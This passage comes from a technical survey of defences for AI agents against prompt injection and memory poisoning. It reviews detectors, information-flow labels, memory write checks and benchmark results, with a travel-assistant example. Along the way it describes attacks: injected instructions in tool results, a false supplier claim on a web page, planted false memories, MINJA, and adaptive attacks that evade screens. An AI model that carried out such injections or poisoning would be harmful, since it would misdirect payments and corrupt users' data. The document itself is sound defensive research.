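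$$r_i = \delta_i^{\top} u, \qquad A_t = \sum_{i \le t} r_i = (h_{t+1} - h_0)^{\top} u$$

DART raises an alarm when the total $A_t$ passes a threshold. Several small shifts can therefore trigger it even if each piece of context looks acceptable on its own. The piece with the highest score is the likely cause. On five of the six models tested, DART picked an injected piece 78 to 83 per cent of the time, compared with 22 to 30 per cent expected by chance.

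Adding up scores also adds up noise, because ordinary tool use moves the hidden state a little at every step. Over a long run, these movements can hide a single attack. On one model, in every harmful run, the plain total peaked before the attack arrived. Wang and colleagues therefore remove from $u$ the average movement of harmless runs and the main ways those runs vary. They set the threshold so that 10 per cent of a separate set of harmless runs exceed it.

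The tests covered six open models and two benchmarks. In MT-AgentRisk, a user splits a harmful task into steps that each look permissible. DART caught every harmful run and falsely flagged an average of 12 per cent of harmless ones, ranging from 0 to 28 per cent across models. ASEval is closer to the travel assistant's situation because it injects instructions into otherwise normal tool use. On ASEval, DART caught 60 to 85 per cent of attacks without a false alarm, whereas the uncorrected direction caught 7 to 40 per cent. The samples seem to have been small. One analysis included 40 harmful runs per model, and if there were as many harmless runs, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7 per cent.

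*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a probe while the model is writing. Signs of harmful content can appear in different layers at different moments, so a small component chooses four layers to read for each new token, based on the prompt and the answer so far. A second component combines the four readings and carries the result forward from token to token. It produces a risk score before the user receives each token, so the runtime can stop a harmful answer partway through.

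The training data only indicates whether a whole answer is harmful. A detector that learns to treat every token of a harmful answer as harmful flags harmless openings. ADTGuard avoids this by checking where its risk score rose in the previous round of training and gradually moving the "harmful" label to that part of the answer. On one benchmark, this cut false positives from 137 to 38, but missed harmful answers rose from 10 to 31.

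Wei and colleagues report F1, a score that combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful answers caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

ADTGuard on the model Qwen3-8B scored between 73.9 and 93.6 out of 100 on five benchmarks, counting an answer as flagged if the alarm goes off at any token. It beat four dedicated guard models on four of the benchmarks, but on the fifth it scored 73.9 and Qwen3Guard-Stream scored 78.3. Wei and colleagues trained a separate detector for each benchmark, so a company with different traffic should expect lower scores. They also tested harmful answers rather than injections in incoming text, and a polite confirmation of a payment to the wrong supplier contains nothing that ADTGuard learned to detect.

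### False alarms and suspicious words

Over-flagging has been a known problem since the first agent benchmarks. Bhowmik reports that in AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, one detector's false positives cut the share of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4o completed when not under attack from 69.0 to 41.5 per cent. Some newer detectors avoid this almost entirely, while others still have false-positive rates that would make an agent useless. PIGuard gave a harmless "Password updated" message the highest possible risk score. A detector's false alarms are easier to predict than its success at catching attacks. Detectors that over-flagged AgentDojo's tool results mostly did so on τ-bench too, so a company can learn a lot about a detector's false alarms by testing it on harmless traffic from the company's own systems.

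Harmless text that contains suspicious words is harder to screen. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) gives the example of a software manual that explains how to ignore whitespace differences when comparing versions of a file. StruQ, a defence that developers train into the model, refused this passage because of the word "ignore". It refused about 70 per cent of the harmless samples containing such words.

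Separate scanners have the same weakness. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that inserting a single trigger word into harmless text raised refusals by 40 to 50 per cent in both specially trained models and separate guard systems, while neutral words had no such effect.

Results for recent detectors depend heavily on the test. NotInject is a set of harmless prompts with one, two or three trigger words each. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the guard model LLaDA-Guard flagged none of these prompts. On prompts with three trigger words, WildGuard flagged 2.7 per cent, Qwen3Guard 3.5 per cent and Granite 10.6 per cent. There are only about 113 prompts for each number of trigger words, so Qwen3Guard's 3.5 per cent is four harmless prompts flagged.

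Shire and Kim used harder harmless texts, including 872 real prompts, taken from public collections, that mention security, system prompts or similar topics, and 600 texts that they wrote themselves. Their best detector had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged 31 per cent of the real prompts. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem, because the detector gave about a third of all the harmless texts a risk score of at least 0.9. Extra training on harmless examples with suspicious wording nearly eliminated false alarms on the researchers' own texts, but many remained on the real prompts.

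These figures describe a deliberately difficult set, and the travel assistant's fares and receipts will rarely discuss prompt injection. An agent that reads security reports or software documentation would process such text every day, so a detector that works well for the travel assistant could be a poor choice for that agent.

### The dispute over detection

Critics doubt that screening can work against a determined attacker. A contributor to SC Media from the security company Sophos calls input filtering the first of three lines of defence and considers it unreliable. The contributor advises companies to assume that attackers will take control of the model, and to limit the damage with controls outside it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found across several defences that attacks revised in response to a defence's results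 get through much more often than fixed attacks. The detection rates in the table above come from fixed attacks, so Liu calls them upper bounds.

Defenders mostly accept this and argue for screening as one layer among several. Liu describes a detector as a filter to combine with stronger controls, not a replacement for them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes combining detectors that work in different ways, so that an attacker has to evade all of them. This helps only if the detectors miss different attacks, and Liu found that nearly all of them miss most instructions to do a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. Apart from PIGuard, which had trained on the benchmark used in this test, no detector caught more than 39 per cent of these instructions.

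Layered defences seem to make attacks harder. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) analyses a public challenge in which people tried to manipulate a defended email assistant. To succeed, an attack had to reach the assistant, get past the defence and trigger a message with the right content to the right address. Only 0.8 per cent of submissions succeeded in the first phase and 0.337 per cent in the second. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had the second-phase chance of success, 200 attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

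Defenders also say that screening reduces the load on stronger controls, which can mean that those controls have fewer attacks to stop or that they have fewer items to examine. If a screen catches 70 per cent of attacks, about 6 of the travel assistant's 20 harmful items a month get through. The payment check then has fewer attacks to stop, but it still examines every payment. If an attacker evades the screen completely, the company is no worse off than it would be without the screen, apart from the false alarms.

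The other approach is to run a slower check only on items that the screen flags. Wang and colleagues suggest using DART this way, to decide when to simulate what the agent might do next. This saves a lot of computation, but any attack that evades the screen also escapes the slower check. That is reasonable for checks the company couldn't run on every item, but it should always run the check on payments, even if the strike page passed the screen.

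## Tracking where information came from

Information-flow control checks where a text came from instead of screening its wording. The runtime labels each piece of data by source, carries the label over when the agent combines data, and checks it before an action. Even if a screen passes the sentence about the approved supplier, the runtime can check the label before the assistant pays and find that the sentence came from a public web page.

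### Two labels and a rule for combining them

Each piece of data gets a confidentiality label, which records who may see it, and an integrity label, which records how far the company trusts it. For the travel assistant, an email from a hotel is labeled private to the employee and the hotel, and untrusted because anyone can write an email.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two integrity values, trusted ($T$) and untrusted ($U$), and express confidentiality as a set of permitted readers. Combined data takes the most restrictive of its parts' labels. If the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, then

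$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ is called the join. Writing each label as an integrity value $i$ and a set of readers $R$, it works like this:

$$(i_x, R_x) \sqcup (i_y, R_y) = (i_x \sqcup i_y,\ R_x \cap R_y), \qquad T \sqcup U = U$$

A result is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every source may read the result. For example, if an employee and her manager may read an itinerary, and the manager and an auditor may read an expense report, then only the manager may read a summary of both.

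The runtime checks the labels before each tool call. According to Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, two policies are enough for most practical cases:

- **Trusted action.** The call may go ahead if the agent decided on it in a trusted context and any argument that needs to be trusted is trusted. A payment needs a trusted payee, for example.
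- **Permitted flow.** Data may go out if every recipient is among its permitted readers.

Kolluri and colleagues apply the first policy to actions with consequences, such as payments. For tools that send data out, satisfying either policy is enough. If nothing untrusted has entered the context, the user presumably wanted the disclosure. The second policy limits what an attacker can learn, though it doesn't stop an injection from steering the agent.

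### The travel assistant with labels

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send a conference organiser a hotel's new booking details, which are in an email from the hotel.

| Step | Integrity of the context | Who may read the context |
|---|---|---|
| The employee makes the request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The assistant reads the hotel's email | Untrusted | The employee and the hotel |
| The assistant proposes a message to the organiser | Untrusted | The employee and the hotel |

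The message fails both policies because the assistant's context was untrusted when it decided to send the message, and the organiser is not a permitted reader. The runtime blocks it, just as it would if the email had contained a hidden instruction to forward the employee's itinerary to an attacker. This approach can block an attack without detecting it, but it also blocks harmless errands like this one.

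The proposed message is refused even though the assistant may have copied only an address and a date from the email, because nobody can yet tell reliably from the message whether the email also changed the recipient. In an ordinary program, an engineer can trace which variables went into a result. A language model processes its whole input together, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes separating the sources inside a model as an open research challenge. The runtime therefore has to assume that everything in the context influenced everything the model wrote, so it gives the message all the labels in the context.

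Researchers have tried to loosen this assumption. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that estimates which messages influenced a response, then has the model generate a new response from those messages alone. The new response can carry a less restrictive label because the model wrote it from fewer inputs.

Another solution is to keep the email away from the model that plans the task. The runtime stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model then requests a message to the organiser with that variable as its body, and the runtime fills in the text when it makes the call. The planning model's context still contains only the employee's request, so the decision to send the message and the choice of recipient are both trusted. The message goes out. (If the company required outgoing mail to satisfy both policies, the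 runtime would still refuse, because the organiser is not a permitted reader.)

The body of the message remains untrusted. If the email contains an injection, the organiser receives it too, and it could cause trouble if the organiser also uses an agent.

### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built this approach into a system called FIDES. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the context. It hides a field in a variable only if showing that field would make the context's label more restrictive. For example, it might leave an email's date visible but hide the subject and body in variables.

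When the planning model needs the contents of a variable, it can inspect the variable, which adds the text to its context and raises the context's label. It can also query a second model that has no tools. The second model's output goes into a new variable, so the label on the planning model's context doesn't rise.

Suppose the employee writes, "If the airline has cancelled my flight, book the usual hotel." The planning model needs only one yes-or-no answer from the airline's email, so it can request that from the second model and then inspect the answer. A false email could still cause an unnecessary booking, but it couldn't change which hotel is booked or add a payment. FIDES can label an answer with its type, so a company can allow one untrusted yes or no to influence a booking while forbidding untrusted free text from doing so.

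Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and planted instructions that exploited knowledge of the agent's tools. They left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, which most of the benchmark's tasks don't need. After they removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks, and 21 succeeded against FIDES without label checks. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. The security therefore came from the checks, and the variables helped the agent complete tasks despite them.

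| Tasks completed without an attack | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With the checks on, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent. It did worse on travel because GPT-4o often misused the variables, and they brought little benefit there. The policies already allowed many of the travel tools to run in an untrusted context. Using OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's travel score from 41 to 68 per cent and its average advantage to 16 points.

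Some of the remaining failures are intentional. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. An injection works the same way, so a better model won't remove the conflict.

The perfect security score has two caveats. First, the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, whereas a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. Second, the guarantee covers only direct flows of data. If the assistant books a wheelchair-accessible room because of a private email, the booking reveals something about the employee. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such indirect flows, because blocking them would essentially stop the agent from making any publicly visible change after a tool call that may read private data.

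### CaMeL and the two-model pattern

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing work between a privileged model, which has tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. FIDES is a flexible version of this pattern. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is stricter.

In CaMeL, the privileged model reads the user's request and writes a complete program for the task in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs it. When the program needs something from a text, such as the arrival date in an email, the quarantined model extracts it. The privileged model never receives the results, so an injection can't add or reorder steps in the program. But the privileged model also can't revise its plan based on what an email contains, whereas FIDES can inspect the email and accept tighter restrictions afterwards.

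Each value in CaMeL also carries "capabilities", a record of where it came from and who may receive it. Before a tool runs, a policy written for that tool checks these records. Girrens and Wang (2026) note in *SPA* that such policies can express conditions that simply comparing labels can't, but that security then depends on each policy being correct and complete. A company with hundreds of tools would have to write many policies correctly.

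Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with a default policy that rejects any tool call whose arguments contain untrusted data. They attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted inputs as equally risky, and propose lighter checks for reading public data and full checks for irreversible actions such as payments. The 67 per cent comes from a separate evaluation, so it doesn't show that CaMeL is more useful than FIDES.

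A fixed plan also leaves the values open to manipulation. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL planned the right two steps, but an injection in the message replaced the ID, and the agent gave access to the attacker. The request "Pay the invoice in my latest email" would expose the travel assistant to the same problem. A policy that required a trusted ID would presumably have stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped the owner's genuine request.

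Information can also leak through the way a program runs. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that contacts a website N times, where N is a secret number. The requests contain nothing private, but anyone with the site's access logs can count them to learn N. One remedy they propose is to cap the number of repetitions when it depends on private data.

### What later systems changed

By 2026, AgentDojo's standard attacks had become too weak to distinguish good defences from bad ones. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL and their own system, ELBA, on the benchmark's Slack tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. Every model resisted all 105 attacks, even with the policies switched off. In the FIDES tests, 60 attacks had succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent on the same kind of tasks.

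The standard attacks fail against newer models, but better ones may still succeed, so Zhou and colleagues also simulated a worst case. Whenever a subagent received text with a planted instruction, they removed its real task so that it saw only that text. Up to 42 per cent of the attacks succeeded without policies, depending on the model, while all 735 attacks on each model failed with them. But the strict labels also kept the agents from finishing some of their work. The agents completed only 40 to 48 per cent of their tasks with policies, compared with 67 to 76 per cent without.

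ELBA lessens this drawback by letting the model that reads untrusted text keep its tools. The agent writes its actions as programs in Haskell, a language whose type system can reject a program before it runs if it has forbidden effects. An existing Haskell library tracks the labels while the program runs. In the travel assistant's case, a subagent that had read the strike page could still look up fares but could not make a payment. Zhou and colleagues found that ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies turned on. They compared the two on only 21 user tasks, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

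Kolluri and colleagues think that counting completed tasks misses the main benefit of labels. Real agents often ask a person to approve every consequential action, but an agent with labels needs to ask only when an action would violate a policy. The usual comparison counts all the tasks the unprotected agent completes but not the approvals it would need in practice. On AgentDojo, a basic form of label tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

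They then built PRUDENTIA, which extends FIDES by letting the planning model know the labels and policies and plan around them. Before opening a variable, the model has to explain why it needs to and which tool calls it expects to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse a text, which changes the text's label to trusted. If an email contains ten errands, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Compared with FIDES, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9 per cent more tasks without human help and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

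Endorsement saves work by making one decision count for many actions, but this also means a mistake can do more harm. If the user endorses the email without noticing an eleventh errand that an attacker has hidden in it, the label check will treat that errand as trusted. The autonomy figures don't include this risk, because Kolluri and colleagues measured them without attacks and assumed the user would approve.

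### Labels across sessions

The false supplier returns to the travel assistant's context five weeks after the strike page. If the runtime has stored the note without its label, the note now looks like one of the company's own records. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* finds this weakness in the attack that planted memories in ChatGPT's macOS app. The app's memory feature would presumably count as a trusted source of the user's preferences, yet text from an outside page could change it. The label therefore has to stay with the note. ("Deciding what may be written to memory" covers what else a record of origin needs.)

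Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, stores the label separately from the value and keeps a description of the value. The description covers the format of the data, the request that produced it, why the agent wanted it and what it represents. The planning model writes the last two before any tool runs, so the strike page can't influence them. When the employee makes a new request, the planning model receives the old descriptions but never the stored values. It writes a complete plan, and SPA checks the labels throughout the plan before running any of it.

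The check covers decisions as well as data. For a step $s$ that uses the values $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, SPA computes

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}(s) = pc \sqcup \lambda(x_1) \sqcup \cdots \sqcup \lambda(x_n)$$

where $\lambda$ is a value's label and $pc$ is the label of the conditions under which the step runs. If the assistant pays a trusted supplier only when an untrusted email reports a cancellation, $pc$ makes the payment step untrusted, even though the payee and the amount are trusted. CaMeL's fixed plan and FIDES's variables don't by themselves provide this.

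For the false supplier, the plan would retrieve the stored value and pass it to the payment tool. Retrieval restores the value's original untrusted label, and the payment tool requires trusted inputs, so SPA rejects the whole plan. The planning model doesn't get a second attempt, because with more attempts it could keep adjusting an unsafe plan until it passed the check.

To test this, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests and called the result AgentDojo-MQ. They used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model.

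| SPA | Tasks completed, single requests | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, several requests | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without label checks | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| With label checks | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The label checks cut the number of completed tasks by almost half and stopped only a few more attacks, because planning in advance had already defeated nearly all of them. The 0.2 per cent attack success rate includes two runs that the benchmark counted as successes although SPA had rejected the plan. Hiding the stored values caused much less trouble. With the checks on, the planning model could work only from descriptions, but it still retrieved the item it needed about 90 per cent of the time when that item was in the store.

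These attacks provide little evidence about poisoned memory. Even when Girrens and Wang let the planning model read the stored values and left the label checks off, the attack success rate was only 0.6 per cent. They explain that most of the planted instructions never turned into a plan for a later request. A test with false account numbers or suppliers would show more clearly whether the label checks are worth using.

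Girrens and Wang suggest recovering some of the lost tasks by setting requirements for individual arguments, or by raising a value's integrity after an explicit check. The travel assistant could look up the invoice's supplier name in the company's supplier table, then pay the account listed there. The account number would come from a trusted source, and a supplier missing from the table would not get paid.

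Ji and colleagues' SEAGENT records the flow of information among users, agents, tools and document collections as a graph. Its policies forbid certain paths through the graph, such as one from an unfiltered outside source to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change. If no policy matches, SEAGENT allows the action, so its protection depends on the policies covering every dangerous path.

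A long conversation makes such a graph hard to maintain. If SEAGENT kept the whole graph, a web search on Monday could cause it to block an unrelated request on Tuesday. If it cleared the graph but kept the text in the agent's context, an instruction from Monday's search could influence Tuesday's actions, and the graph would not show it. SEAGENT therefore clears both the graph and the context after each request. It keeps earlier user requests and tool results in a separate store, each tagged with its origin. For a new request, a model selects the relevant entries. SEAGENT then adds them to the agent's context and adds their origins to the new graph.

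The selecting model may only choose entries, not rewrite them. A summary could make a sentence from the strike page look like the assistant's own conclusion, but an unchanged entry stays linked to the page. If the entry about the false supplier is relevant to the cancelled flight, it returns with its origin, and the policy can block the payment. The approach relies on the selecting model to find the entries that the agent needs for legitimate work.

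Ji and colleagues report that no attack in their benchmarks succeeded against SEAGENT and that it completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent. They measured security on AgentDojo and another attack benchmark, but measured usefulness on two other sets of tasks, so the results don't show that SEAGENT avoids the loss of usefulness that FIDES and SPA had on AgentDojo.

### Dividing the work among several agents

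Labels also spread from agent to agent. If one agent reads private mail and reports to a second, the second agent's context is labeled private too, and so is everything it passes on. Researchers call this gradual spread "label creep".

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied how the arrangement of agents affects it. They used a simulation without any language models. In most of the experiments, each simulated task consisted of 20 tool calls, some of which depended on the results of others. Certain calls introduced a sensitive label, and any agent that received labelled information kept the label for the rest of the task. The researchers measured lost utility as

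$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{calls that introduce a sensitive label or run under one}}{\text{all calls}}$$

and used the number of communication channels between agents as a stand-in for the cost of enforcement.

Arrangements with more direct channels lost less utility. The correlation between the density of channels and lost utility was as strong as −0.96, though this is based on only nine arrangements. In a star, where all messages pass through a central coordinator, the coordinator collects the labels on everything it handles and passes them on to agents that didn't need the information. With five working agents and four sensitive calls, the star lost about 5 percentage points more utility than an ideal arrangement with a direct channel wherever the task needed one. A ring lost about 3 points more than the ideal, and a mesh, in which every agent has a channel to every other, matched it.

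Using more agents reduced the loss of utility because each agent has a separate context, but it also adds channels to monitor. A mesh needs 10 channels for five agents and 190 for twenty. A random network with about 70 per cent fewer channels performed almost as well as the mesh.

Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents also reduced lost utility in every arrangement. For the travel company, this suggests having one agent read private mail and another search for public fares, with a direct channel only where one needs the other's results. The simulation results can't be used to predict how many real tasks this would save, because the policy doesn't block every action under a sensitive label, and the number of channels is only a rough measure of cost.

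Even the ideal arrangement left many calls under a sensitive label, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe way to lower confidentiality labels. PRUDENTIA has no general mechanism for this. Kolluri and colleagues instead have people approve individual disclosures, because whether private information may be shared often depends on the situation.

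## Deciding what may be written to memory

A label limits what the travel assistant can do with the note about the false supplier, but a check before the note was saved could have kept it out of memory.

A write check is a monitor that examines entries before they are saved to memory. It determines who is writing, through which channel, what kind of content the entry contains and whether it conflicts with existing entries. It then accepts the entry, holds it for confirmation or rejects it.

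### The steps of a write check

The employee, the assistant, a subagent and a booking tool might all write to the same store. The runtime has to identify the writer from the login or connection, not from the text, because a web page can also contain the words "the user asked you to save this". *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes a sensible rule from Aegis, an open-source memory layer that Karunanidhi's company develops: a writer may give an entry a lower trust level than its own but never a higher one.

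The assistant writes most of the notes itself, whatever prompted them, so knowing the writer isn't enough. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* therefore distinguishes four channels by what triggers a write and what determines its content.

| Channel | Trigger | What determines the content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The order | "Remember that I prefer aisle seats" |
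| Standing policy | Anything the agent reads and thinks worth keeping | The model's judgment | The note about the supplier |
| Compaction | A long conversation, or the end of a session | The model's summary | A summary of a planned trip |
| Learned procedure | A task the agent has completed | The model's account of how it did the task | A routine for rebooking flights |

The check can accept a direct order from the employee and reject the same order from a web page. The other three channels are harder to control because the model generates the wording, which may depend on anything in its context.

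How much harm a false entry can do depends on the kind of content. A wrong seat preference is a nuisance compared with a wrong payee, which costs money. Saved procedures carry the most risk because the agent follows them step by step. According to the same study, an agent that refines its own procedures may treat every step that ran without an error as sound, including one that an attacker added. The simplest protection for the travel assistant is to let it save only preferences and travel dates, and to keep suppliers in the company's supplier table, which it cannot edit.

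Next, the check compares the entry with stored notes and company records. A conflict is a reason to look more closely, but the new entry may be correct, since people change their seat preferences. The check should also count independent sources instead of matching entries, because an attacker can easily repeat a claim. It finds no conflict if the false entry is the first on its subject.

Holding an entry is a useful alternative to accepting or rejecting it immediately. The runtime keeps a held entry out of later context windows until a person confirms it. The request for confirmation should name the source, as in "A web page about a rail strike describes this firm as an approved supplier. Save this?"

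### A ready-made guard and its 15 harmless samples

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, hosts Agent Memory Guard, an open-source project that screens what goes into an agent's memory. In a test, it caught 37 of 40 attacks and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless samples.

The second result establishes very little. If a guard wrongly flags a share $p$ of harmless entries, its chance of passing 15 independent samples without a false alarm is

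$$(1 - p)^{15}$$

For $p = 0.2$, this is about 3.5 per cent, so a guard that wrongly flagged a fifth of all harmless notes would get a perfect score about once in 28 tests. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from zero to about 22 per cent. If the travel assistant proposed 500 harmless notes a month, the test result would be consistent with the guard blocking anywhere from none of them to about 100.

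The detection rate is somewhat better established. Catching 37 of 40 attacks gives a rate of 92.5 per cent, with a confidence interval of about 80 to 97 per cent. To show that the false-positive rate is below 1 per cent, a company would need roughly 300 harmless samples with no false alarms. It could take these from its own agent's notes.

### Plain false statements

A detection rate also depends on which attacks the test includes. In August 2026, Karunanidhi published an experiment with an attack that contains no instructions. He took 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is hidden in about 50 sessions of chat history. For each one, he gave a language model the question and the correct answer. The model wrote a plausible wrong answer and three short exchanges that stated it as fact. In one case, the user has 20 Spotify playlists and the planted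 memory gives the number as 15.

The exchanges reused the wording of the question, but Karunanidhi did not otherwise tune them to evade the screen or rank highly in searches. The resulting 360 false memories made up 1.2 per cent of the corpus. A second model then answered each question from the 15 highest-ranked memories, with "I don't know" allowed as an answer.

Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A false memory ranked first for every question. False memories took up three of the 15 places in the retrieved text, or 20 per cent, so the search returned every false memory there was.

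Aegis had screened all of these entries in four stages. It checks an entry's length and format, looks for secrets such as passwords, compares the text with known injection patterns and can then ask a language model for a verdict. It refused none of the 360 false entries, but it refused 109 of 124,462 exchanges while loading the benchmark's genuine conversations, because they seemed to contain leaked passwords or keys.

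The screen is reasonably good at its intended job. In a separate test, Karunanidhi found that it caught 83.2 per cent of injections hidden in tool results and wrongly flagged 3.5 per cent of the prompts in NotInject, which are harmless but contain suspicious words. The false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent in his abstract is for a version without the language model, and that version caught only 62 per cent of the injections. All of its detections came from the search for secrets, which reacted to strings in the attacks that resembled passwords, and the injection patterns caught none.

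Unlike the 15 harmless samples, the 360 failures are enough for a firm conclusion. The three exchanges about each question are similar, so 120 may be a fairer count, but even 120 failures make a true refusal rate above about 3 per cent unlikely. Karunanidhi is testing his own company's product, which might be a concern if the result were flattering, but it is not.

He calls this the weakest attack of its kind that he could construct. That is true of the wording, but the attacker also had to predict each question and get three entries about it into memory. The author of a web page usually can't predict how many playlists someone will ask about. It is much easier to predict that a travel assistant will sooner or later need a supplier for urgent rebooking. ("Deciding what may be recalled from memory and documents" covers Karunanidhi's attempts to limit the damage by ranking memories by trust.)

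### Can a text reveal that it is false?

Karunanidhi argues that a better text scanner wouldn't have helped, because telling a false statement from a true one generally requires information from outside the text. This is hard to dispute for his playlist example. If one user has 15 playlists and another has 20, "You have 15 playlists" is true for the first and false for the second, but a scanner that reads only the sentence has to classify it the same way for both users.

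But a write check can also compare a new sentence with what is already stored. In this experiment, the genuine conversation about 20 playlists was already in the store, so a check for conflicts might have found that the two numbers differed. None of Aegis's four stages makes this comparison, and Karunanidhi didn't test a check that does. Such a check would also have flagged legitimate changes. Of LongMemEval's 500 questions, 78 concern facts that the user later updated, so rejecting every conflict would have left the memory out of date.

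Some false statements are also suspicious in themselves. The evidence comes from MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless examples in the June 2026 study *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*. Some attacks have recognisable wording, such as an order to remember something. Others have none, such as a network guide that falsely describes re-entering a password at an outside address as standard procedure. The study tested four defences designed to stop prompt injection.

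| Defence | Flagged: attacks with recognisable wording | Flagged: attacks without it | Flagged: harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |

CommandSans and DataFilter flagged harmless examples more often than they flagged attacks without recognisable wording, so they were no help against these attacks. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its judge, caught 42.5 per cent of them with very few false alarms, which is much better than 0 of 360 but still far from adequate.

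The difference is probably in what the statements are about. A sentence that sends people's passwords to an unfamiliar address is suspicious even if no one can check it, while a statement of how many playlists there are isn't. The false supplier claim is in between. If a guard model flags it as odd for a news page, that should be enough to hold the note.

Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of attacks without recognisable wording from 18.3 to 46.7 per cent, but it caught slightly fewer of the other attacks, and its overall false-positive rate rose from 0.3 to 5.3 per cent. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks did not improve it.

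### How freely the agent writes

MPBench also measures what happens without these defences. After the agent finishes a task, a language model checks whether the planted content is in memory. A later session tests whether the agent acts on it. The researchers ran two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with the same model and their default settings. In the table, "followed" means the share of stored entries that later influenced the agent.

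| Planted content | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: followed | HERMES: stored | HERMES: followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| An order that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
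| An invented record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| A harmful step in a learned procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates gives an attacker's overall chance of success. For a false fact, it is about 0.5 per cent against OpenClaw and 27 per cent against HERMES. Both agents use the same model, so their designs must account for most of this gap. HERMES has a broader policy on what to save, and it summarises its memory after only 2,200 characters. It also puts the stored entries into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves entries only when it searches its memory.

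A narrower write policy therefore looks like an effective defence, and it doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. The agent also remembers less under such a policy, and the study doesn't measure that loss. The exact rates may not carry over to other models. In some tasks, the researchers gave the agent the planted text in a block marked as external data instead of letting it find the text through a tool.

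### MINJA and the empty memory

The best-known figures on memory poisoning come from MINJA, an attack that Dong and colleagues introduced in 2025. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that shares one memory among all its users. By sending only normal-looking queries, the attacker leads the agent to write misleading records, which it later retrieves for another user. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports that MINJA got its records into memory in over 95 per cent of attempts and, on most datasets, changed the victim's answer in over 70 per cent.

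Sunil and colleagues argue that these rates reflect idealised conditions, especially a memory with few legitimate entries. They tried 50 versions of the same attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients, aiming to make it return one patient's data when asked about another.

| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved | Success against GPT-4o-mini | Success against Llama-3.1-8B |
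|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

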